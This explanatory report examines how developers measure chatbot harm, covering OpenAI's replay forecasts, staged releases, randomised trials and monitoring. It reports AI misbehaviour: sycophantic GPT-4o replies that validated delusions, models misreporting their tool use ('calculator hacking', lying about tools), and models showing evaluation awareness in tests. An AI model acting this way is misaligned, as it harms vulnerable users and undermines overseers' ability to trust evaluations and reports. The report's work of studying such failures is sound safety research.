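The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer.

OpenAI included only users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information first. It left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from its own employees and business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. It also left out traffic from its coding product, Codex, and from its API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

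Some of these exclusions could greatly affect the measured rates of psychological harm. A person who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts may be more likely to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing. Excluding the API also leaves out companion apps that other companies run on OpenAI models. The measured rates could therefore be too low for the whole user base, but the published data aren't enough to tell by how much.

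The graders covered 20 categories, and three of them directly concern harm to the user:

- **Self-harm:** unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide.
- **Mental health:** replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.
- **Emotional reliance:** encouraging harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the relationship with the user.

Most of the other disallowed-content categories, such as hate, extremism and help with violent crime, mainly concern harm to other people. Another group covers misleading the user, such as by fabricating facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Misleading answers could hurt someone who relies on them for a medical decision, but the graders don't separate such cases from trivial ones.

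### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay did best at predicting whether a type of misbehavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test of hard prompts, which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, in the nine categories that have such a test. Over three releases, real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in seven.

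Five cases account for the whole difference, and three of those involve extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the hard extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. None of the 13 cases concerns direct harm to the user. The nine categories don't include mental health or emotional reliance, and the self-harm rate never changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

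The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, however, OpenAI would have forecast about as well overall by assuming that every rate would stay where it was with GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scoring rule gives the most weight to common behaviours, so the result depends heavily on a few kinds of deception.

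| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In all three categories of direct harm to the user, the old rate was closer to the real rate than the forecast was. For self-harm and mental health, this could easily be chance, because those forecasts rest on roughly 11 and six flagged replies from about 200,000 replayed conversations. The forecast for emotional reliance rests on about 21, and chance can't plausibly explain a real rate three times as high. If the same gap applied to all 18 billion messages users sent each week in 2025, OpenAI would have failed to foresee almost four million bad replies a week.

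The largest error was a 21-fold underprediction of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any difference in what users write. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay and the real product. With a perfectly realistic replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed the suspected main cause, which was that the replay and the product used different systems to generate replies.

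The old rate is a strong baseline because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. But a developer that always assumes no change will never get a warning before release. Replay predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. The clearest success was "lying about tools", whose rate replay correctly predicted would triple.

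A further weakness is that OpenAI registered the published forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4, although the team hadn't yet looked at the results. It had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the release, and then made the replay more realistic. The earlier forecasts weren't significantly better at predicting the results than either the old rates or the hard prompts.

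The study provides absolute failure rates in live traffic, which OpenAI's October 2025 post did not. Combining these rates with the post's figures doesn't give a reliable estimate of the second factor in the chain from risky situation to harm, because the two sets of figures come from different periods, models and definitions. Dividing 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies by the 50 messages per 100,000 with signs of suicidal thinking or planning gives a failure rate of about 7%. But the same calculation for emotional reliance gives 107%, which is impossible if failures occur only after messages with signs of reliance.

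### Replay in later releases

OpenAI used the method again for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report it published with the model in July. It replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so that any bias in the replay would affect both. OpenAI forecast that bad mental health replies would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies.

In the same report's tests with adversarial simulated users, mental health failures fell from 18% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 20-fold improvement compared with less than twofold in the replay. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI built the simulated conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. A developer estimating the benefit to ordinary users should give more weight to the replay.

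OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay system too much. It said it would prioritize such checks. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts for emotional reliance and mental health have become more accurate since GPT-5.4.

By September, OpenAI was also using replay to compare models on its own employees' coding tasks. But the disallowed content and mental health sections of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report only tests with hard prompts and simulated users, so they don't forecast how often real users would get a bad reply.

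### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. If the model treats a simulated suicidal user with more care than a real one, a test that finds no harm is misleading. Replay should reduce evaluation awareness, because everything in the conversation before the new reply is real.

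Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write the replies and checked in three ways whether the model took the conversations for tests. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended), and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

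| Share of transcripts | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The 5% of real conversations that were flagged are false alarms. Many came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The classifier flagged replayed conversations about as often, so it could barely distinguish them from real ones.

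The figure of nearly 100% for traditional evaluations is less alarming than it looks, because the classifier was answering a direct question about a finished transcript and often relied on obvious clues such as an exam-style question. While answering the coding and mathematics tests, the model never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning, but it did so in 27% of the tests designed to tempt a model into scheming. The comparison included no mental health tests, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises that a user in crisis is simulated.

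Newer models seem to notice more often that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. These tasks are harder to replay than a chat because another language model has to imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which a judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair and chose the replayed one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

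The outside evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra without using replay. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model showed this awareness and Apollo had only a short time for testing.

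### A version that outsiders can run

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which gave people free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The study had newer models rewrite the last reply in each conversation and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

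Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on OpenAI's recent private conversations, but still useful. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader increased the average error only slightly.

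WildChat is probably a poor source for the harms that matter most here. Its users knew that strangers might read their chats, which would discourage many people from writing about suicide or an intimate attachment to a chatbot. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, so the sample has little material on delusions that develop over hundreds of messages. An outside group also needs access to the new model before release to forecast anything. After release, it can still use the same conversations to compare models from different companies.

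### How rare a failure can replay find?

OpenAI states that, in its experiments, replay could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. It replayed about that many conversations for a release, so a behaviour at that rate would appear only once on average. This detection limit is high for a product with a billion users, because a failure at that rate could affect one user in 150 each year if it occurred at random.

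Finding a new type of failure takes more cases than measuring a known one. For the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after release, Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and it found no new type of failure.

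The evidence for that assumption is thin. Calculator hacking is the only new type of misalignment OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic during the period, and a replay audit would have caught it before the release of GPT-5.1. But OpenAI established this afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. The audit also looked for misaligned behaviour in general, so it may not be good at detecting an unfamiliar kind of psychological harm.

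Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Replaying one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% would require replaying 30 million. They recommend other tests for such failures. They also suggest including more high-risk conversations in the sample and then correcting for their overrepresentation, much as importance sampling does for rare answers.

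Replaying conversations that a detector has flagged could help a great deal with suicidal crises. At the 2025 rates, a random sample of 200,000 messages contains only about 100 with signs of suicidal thinking or planning and 20 with signs of psychosis or mania. If a developer instead replayed 100,000 messages with signs of suicidal thinking or planning, it would get a thousand times as many relevant replies with about half the computing. The developer would still miss people who only hint at their intentions, because the detector wouldn't flag their conversations.

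### What one new reply can't show

A replay stops after the new model's first reply, so the user never responds to it. This matters little for sudden harms, but when harm builds up gradually, much of the risk depends on how the user reacts and how the model then responds.

Because the developer samples individual messages, long conversations are well represented in the replay, including some in which a user is already deep in a delusion. If the new model endorses the delusion, the grader can flag it. But the old model helped bring the conversation to that point, so replay can't show whether the new one would have calmed the user down 50 messages earlier or made things worse sooner.

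Suppose that 0.03% of messages come from users who have become attached to the chatbot, and that the new model encourages dependence in 10% of its replies to them and in none of its replies to other users. The replay will forecast three bad replies per 100,000. Now suppose the new model is also a little warmer with everyone. Each warm reply is acceptable on its own, but after some weeks three times as many messages come from attached users, and the real rate rises to nine per 100,000. Although the replay measured the model's behaviour correctly, its forecast was a third of the real rate because $D_X$ had moved away from $D_Y$.

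The forecast for emotional reliance in GPT-5.4 was too low by about the same factor, but that match doesn't show that this is what happened. Differences between the replay and the product caused most of the study's largest errors, and changes in what users wrote mattered less. OpenAI also reports that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve results in preliminary experiments.

However, the study was not designed to detect slow effects. Its graders judged only the last reply, so they couldn't flag harm that built up over a long series of individually harmless replies. The study measured GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after its release, which is too short a period to detect a dependence that takes two months to form.

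## What can staged releases and controlled experiments detect?

To find out how people respond to a new model over several weeks, a developer has to let some people use it. In a *staged release*, perhaps 0.1% of users get the new version first, followed by 1%, 10% and finally everyone. The developer looks for problems before each increase and goes back to the old version if it finds any.

If the developer chooses the first users at random and compares them with users who stay on the old version, the release is also a randomised experiment, which software companies call an A/B test. The two groups will be alike on average in age, health and everything else, so only the new version or chance can explain a difference between them. The developer should assign each person, rather than each conversation, to a version, because the experiment can't measure the effect of using one version for two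 months if people keep switching between them.

After the release, the developer can keep a random 1% or so of users on the old version. With this *holdback group*, the developer can compare the two versions for months instead of days.

### How much each stage can detect

In the earlier example, a new version raises the rate of some outcome from 15 to 16 users in 10,000. If the developer of a chatbot with a billion weekly users gives that version to 0.1% of them (a million people) and compares them with an equally large group on the old version, there will be about 1,600 cases in the first group and 1,500 in the second. This assumes that the outcome appears while the stage is still running and that the developer recognises every case. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is $\sqrt{1{,}600+1{,}500} \approx 56$, so the excess of 100 cases is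 only 1.8 standard errors. A test at the usual 5% level requires 1.96, so the developer would probably miss the harm.

| Share on the new version | Users in each group | Excess cases | Excess in standard errors | Chance of detecting it | Smallest excess detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 | 0.6 | 9% | 5.3 per 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 100 | 1.8 | 43% | 1.6 per 10,000 |
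| 1% | 10 million | 1,000 | 5.7 | over 99.9% | 0.5 per 10,000 |
| 10% | 100 million | 10,000 | 18 | nearly 100% | 0.15 per 10,000 |

When the release reaches 1% of users, the excess is nearly six standard errors, so the developer is almost certain to detect it. A developer that went straight to a full release after detecting no excess at 0.1% would have a better than even chance of harming 100,000 people without any warning.

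The comparison group can also be larger than the group on the new version. Comparing the first million users of the new version with everyone else raises the excess to 2.5 standard errors and the chance of detecting it to about 70%, without exposing more people to the new version.

Large developers therefore have enough users to detect an excess of one in 10,000, but they lack time and a valid measure of the outcome.

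A company can see conversations, ratings and return visits, but not hospital stays or broken marriages. It could survey users about these, but if 5% of the ten million people in each group replied, the expected excess would shrink from 1,000 cases to 50, or 1.3 standard errors, and people in hospital would be among the least likely to reply. An automatic detector doesn't depend on replies, but if its error rate differs slightly between the two versions, the difference can look like a real harm, and in a huge sample it would be statistically significant.

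A developer may replace a model version before a slow harm appears. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A developer could keep a holdback group on the old model through several updates, but comparing that group with updated users would measure the combined effect of those updates, without identifying which one caused it.

Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, but only 439 responded to a second survey about a year later. A company can see which accounts are still active, but a user who stops using the service may have lost interest, switched to a competitor or become seriously ill.

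### Why checking every day causes false alarms

Checking the results of a staged release every day and stopping as soon as they look bad increases the risk of a false alarm, because a significant difference could appear by chance at any check. If two versions are equally safe, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks the chance is about 14%, and with 20 it is about 25%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes ordinary p-values and confidence intervals as "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while continuously monitoring a test.

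A *sequential test* solves this by setting a stricter threshold in advance. For five evenly spaced checks, the developer can require 2.41 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Suppose the developer uses this test in the 1% stage, checking after every two million users per group. The expected excess at the first check is 2.5 standard errors, so the developer has a slightly better than even chance of stopping after a fifth of the planned sample.

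An *always-valid* test allows any number of checks. One simple version comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald formulated in 1945. For two equally large groups and the rates in the example, the rule is:

- Start with a score of 1.
- Multiply the score by 32/31 whenever someone on the new version suffers the outcome.
- Multiply it by 30/31 whenever someone on the old version does.
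- Stop the release if the score ever reaches 20.

The multipliers come from comparing two possibilities. If the new version causes the excess, 16 of every 31 cases will occur among its users, and if it doesn't, half will. Dividing 16/31 by 1/2 gives 32/31 for the new version, and dividing the remaining 15/31 by 1/2 gives 30/31 for the old one.

If the versions are equally safe, the next case is equally likely to multiply the score by 32/31 or by 30/31, which average to 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the developer checks after every case indefinitely.

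If the new version adds one case per 10,000 users, the score reaches 20 after about 5,800 cases on average, when each group has had about 1.9 million users. By then, the new version will have harmed about 190 people. If it adds five cases per 10,000, about 210,000 users per group are enough. A developer that is more concerned about missing a harm than delaying a release could stop at a score of 10, which allows up to a 10% chance of a false alarm and detects the smaller increase after about 1.4 million users per group.

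The rule works less well if the developer misjudges the size of the harm. When the true excess is less than about half the assumed excess, the score tends to fall and may never reach 20. *Empirical Bayes Multistage Testing for Large-Scale Experiments* (2022) describes a common remedy, the mixture sequential probability ratio test, which averages the scores for many possible effect sizes so the developer doesn't have to choose one. With any of these rules, stopping a release early tends to exaggerate the estimated harm, because the release stops when the results look unusually bad.

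### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These methods don't help if the experiment measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI A/B tested an update to GPT-4o, got encouraging results and released it. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so training on them probably made the problem worse.

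Before the release, OpenAI reviewed the model in four ways:

- **Offline tests** covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.
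- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- **A small A/B test** measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI went with the good numbers despite the experts' unease. It started the release on Thursday, 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday, 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

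Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a longer account in the New York Times in November 2025. The Decoder's summary of it, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. Management released HH even though the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's own account is milder and says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, people who had talked to the model had doubts, but OpenAI gave the A/B results more weight.

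The Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update can't have caused all of these cases, because it was in use for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders were already receiving puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

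An A/B test measures only how much better or worse the new version is than the old one, so it cannot reveal a harm that both versions cause equally, however large the groups are. Measuring the total effect of a chatbot requires a comparison with people who don't use one.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. Volunteers can report problems early, but they aren't a random sample of users.

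Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the experts. Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, stressed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had tests for sycophancy. Both criticisms are fair, but for detecting rare harms, better tests would probably be more useful than giving experts more say. The experts noticed the sycophancy because it affected ordinary conversations, but a few dozen testers would almost never come across a problem that affects one user in 10,000.

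### Why satisfaction can rise while some users are harmed

Suppose a new version raises satisfaction by one point on a 100-point scale for 9,999 users and lowers it by 50 points for the one user it harms. The average still rises by 0.995 points, so the harm can't be detected from the average alone.

The real situation may be worse, because the harmed user may rate the new version higher. Someone who believes they have made a great discovery will probably like a chatbot that agrees. They may also come back more often, which a developer who measures return visits would count as a success.

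In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o without telling them which was which. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version. In a separate three-week trial, people who discussed personal problems with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). An A/B test based on users' preferences would therefore have favoured the sycophantic version despite its worse effect on social satisfaction.

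A model's appeal can also change over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activations of an open model to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, but people using those versions were becoming sadder each week about ending their conversations. A test lasting a few days would have missed most of this growing attachment.

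### Randomised trials of chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large trial with ChatGPT, a collaboration between OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned them at random to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

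Differences between the groups were small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also a little less dependent on the chatbot. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who had open-ended ones. Some of the advantages of voice disappeared among people who used it longer each day.

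The trial's best-known result is that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less social at the end. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so this isn't a randomised comparison. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

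Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI considered it too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not take up the safety researchers' idea of suggesting breaks during very long sessions until months later, after reports of severe cases.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). The difference was still there two weeks after the break ended. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person, though their general well-being didn't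 measurably change.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result suggests that even ordinary use may displace some human contact. However, participants knew how long they had to abstain, which may have influenced their answers. The study also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably left out some of the most dependent users.

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 participants and included a group without AI. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others. The lower social satisfaction was an exploratory result, so another trial should confirm it before anyone relies on the exact figure.

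Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional health compared with the relationship-avoiding ones (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 SD). But they increased the share of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, by about one person in 23. This shows that a minority of users can change even when the average effect is close to zero, though the pattern is not a diagnosis of dependence.

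The longest of these trials lasted six months. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, 2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress and gave some of them access to an AI mental health app. Access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, with no evidence of harm. The app was designed for mental health care, so the result may not apply to general chatbots.

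The smallest average difference that a trial can detect with 80% power is about

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $d$ is in standard deviations and $n$ is the number of people in each of the two groups. The table applies this to each trial's main comparison, assuming that the groups were equally large.

| Comparison | Participants | Length | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
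| ChatGPT by text or by voice | 981 | 4 weeks | 0.22 SD |
| 14 days or one day without AI | 625 | 2 weeks | 0.22 SD |
| Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 1,364 in four groups | 3 weeks | 0.21 SD |
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding chatbot | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 0.14 SD |
| Mental health app or no access | 1,964 | 6 months | 0.13 SD |

Researchers can detect smaller effects than this by measuring people several times and adjusting for their initial scores. Judging by its confidence interval for emotional health, the trial by Kirk and colleagues could detect a difference of about 0.07 SD. Dolan (2026) reports in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the trial by Zhao and colleagues was planned to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, but it found a significant effect a third that size.

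All of these trials are far too small to detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Even with 2,000 people using the chatbot, there would be an 82% chance that none suffered it. Comparing average scores is also an inefficient way to look for such a harm. If each affected user's score worsened by three standard deviations, the average would move by 0.0003 SD. Detecting that shift would take about 174 million people per group, compared with 2.4 million if researchers counted cases against the background rate of 15 per 10,000.

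A small shift in the average can produce many severe cases if it affects everyone. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and a chatbot makes all its users lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the effect in the deactivation trial. The share of users more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 60 more people per 10,000. A trial with a few thousand participants can detect this kind of harm, but not a harm that affects only a few people.

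### Is it ethical to experiment on users who don't know about it?

Participants in the OpenAI-MIT trial consented, an ethics board approved the study, and each survey ended with information about mental health support. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants' welfare throughout. People in a company's A/B test usually don't know they are in one. If the company thinks a new version might handle suicidal crises worse, it is exposing people to a risk they never agreed to, partly to learn from what happens to them.

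The usual reply is that releasing a model to everyone at once is also an experiment, but one without a control group, so the developer might never discover the harm. Users don't consent to that kind of release either, and it puts far more of them at risk. In the earlier example, a stage with 0.1% of users would harm about 100 people, while a full release would harm 100,000 over the same period.

This is a good argument for staged release when the developer would otherwise release the model to everyone and has no strong reason to think it is worse than the old one. It doesn't justify giving people a version the developer expects to be harmful just to measure the harm, or keeping a holdback group on an old version after the evidence shows the new one is safer. The developer should therefore set its stopping rule before the experiment starts and apply it to harm in either group.

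The argument also depends on the experiment measuring harm. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 exposed some users to the sycophantic model before everyone else, but it mainly measured whether they liked and used the model. The test therefore put those users at risk with little chance of protecting anyone.

Asking for consent would respect users more, but it would change who takes part. People in a crisis may be less likely to volunteer, and a trial without them can't show how the model responds to them. A compromise would be to tell all users that the developer compares versions, let them opt out, and have an independent board review any experiment that could affect people's mental health. The developer could also keep users with recent signs of a crisis out of the first stage and include them, with closer monitoring, once the new version had shown no problems among other users. That would protect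 them from the most obvious failures, but harms specific to people in crisis would appear only in the later stages.

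## What do companies monitor after release, and what must they report?

After a full release, the developer has no comparison group unless it has kept some users on the old version (a holdback group). It has far more conversations than any trial could collect, but too many for people to read. In 2025, users sent 18 billion messages a week. A person who read one every five seconds for 40 hours a week would read 28,800, so reading them all would take about 625,000 people.

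Companies use software to screen conversations, and people review a small share of what it flags. An even smaller share leads to action, such as a ban, a message to a parent or a call to the police. Separately, companies count patterns across many conversations without identifying anyone.

### From an automatic flag to a human decision

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Automated tools screen what users write and do. These include classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained staff then review each flagged account or conversation in context, including earlier patterns of behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If that investigation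 finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Most of that post concerns violence. When the person at risk is the user, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent when both the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The company also announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive such alerts.

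Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November 2025 that when OpenAI received the first reports of delusional users, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. An investigator at OpenAI has described a team that tries to catch what the company's other systems miss, with specialists in child safety, scams, terrorism, violence and covert influence operations. These specialties all concern people who misuse the chatbot. A user whose delusion the chatbot reinforces has broken no rule, so a team looking for rule-breakers has little reason to open the conversation.

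Staff numbers also limit human review. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, 1.5 million out of a billion users would show signs of suicidal planning each week. If each case took ten minutes to review, this would require 6,250 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. If a suicidal crisis is reviewed a few days late, the review can still improve the statistics but may not help the user.

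Even a timely review can end in the wrong decision. The Decoder reports that OpenAI staff debated whether a user's violent conversations met the threshold for alerting the Canadian police, months before a school shooting in February 2026 that killed eight people. The company had already found the conversations, so better detection wouldn't have changed the outcome. OpenAI later wrote to a Canadian minister that it had changed its referral rules and would keep strengthening them. By April, its criteria allowed it to refer a user who never states a target, a method and a time. A looser threshold will catch more real threats but also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting.

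OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every five million weekly users. It gave no breakdown of the referrals (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Without knowing how many conversations reviewers looked at or how many threats they missed, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is high or low. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report, which Constantin expects in 2027 (*ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

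Reports of child sexual abuse material show how much companies can report when the law requires it. US law requires online services to report this material when they find it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. That is about 300 times as many per quarter as the police referrals. Known images are also easy to recognise by their digital fingerprints. Psychological harm can't be detected this way, and US federal law has no equivalent reporting requirement for it.

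A much larger group of people reads ChatGPT conversations to help improve the chatbot. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate its replies to real users, partly to make it less sycophantic. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations, but not usernames. A contractor could therefore notice that a reply endorses a delusion and help correct the next model, but would have no way to find out what happened to the user afterwards.

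### Counting patterns without reading the conversations

A company can learn how common a problem is without knowing who has it. In Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups that contain too few conversations or users, and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see each group's description and size, but not the conversations.

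The minimum group size protects privacy but also limits what Clio can find. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, a problem that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000 appears about 150 times, which may well be enough to form a group. A problem that appears only twice will be merged into a larger group or left out, however serious it is.

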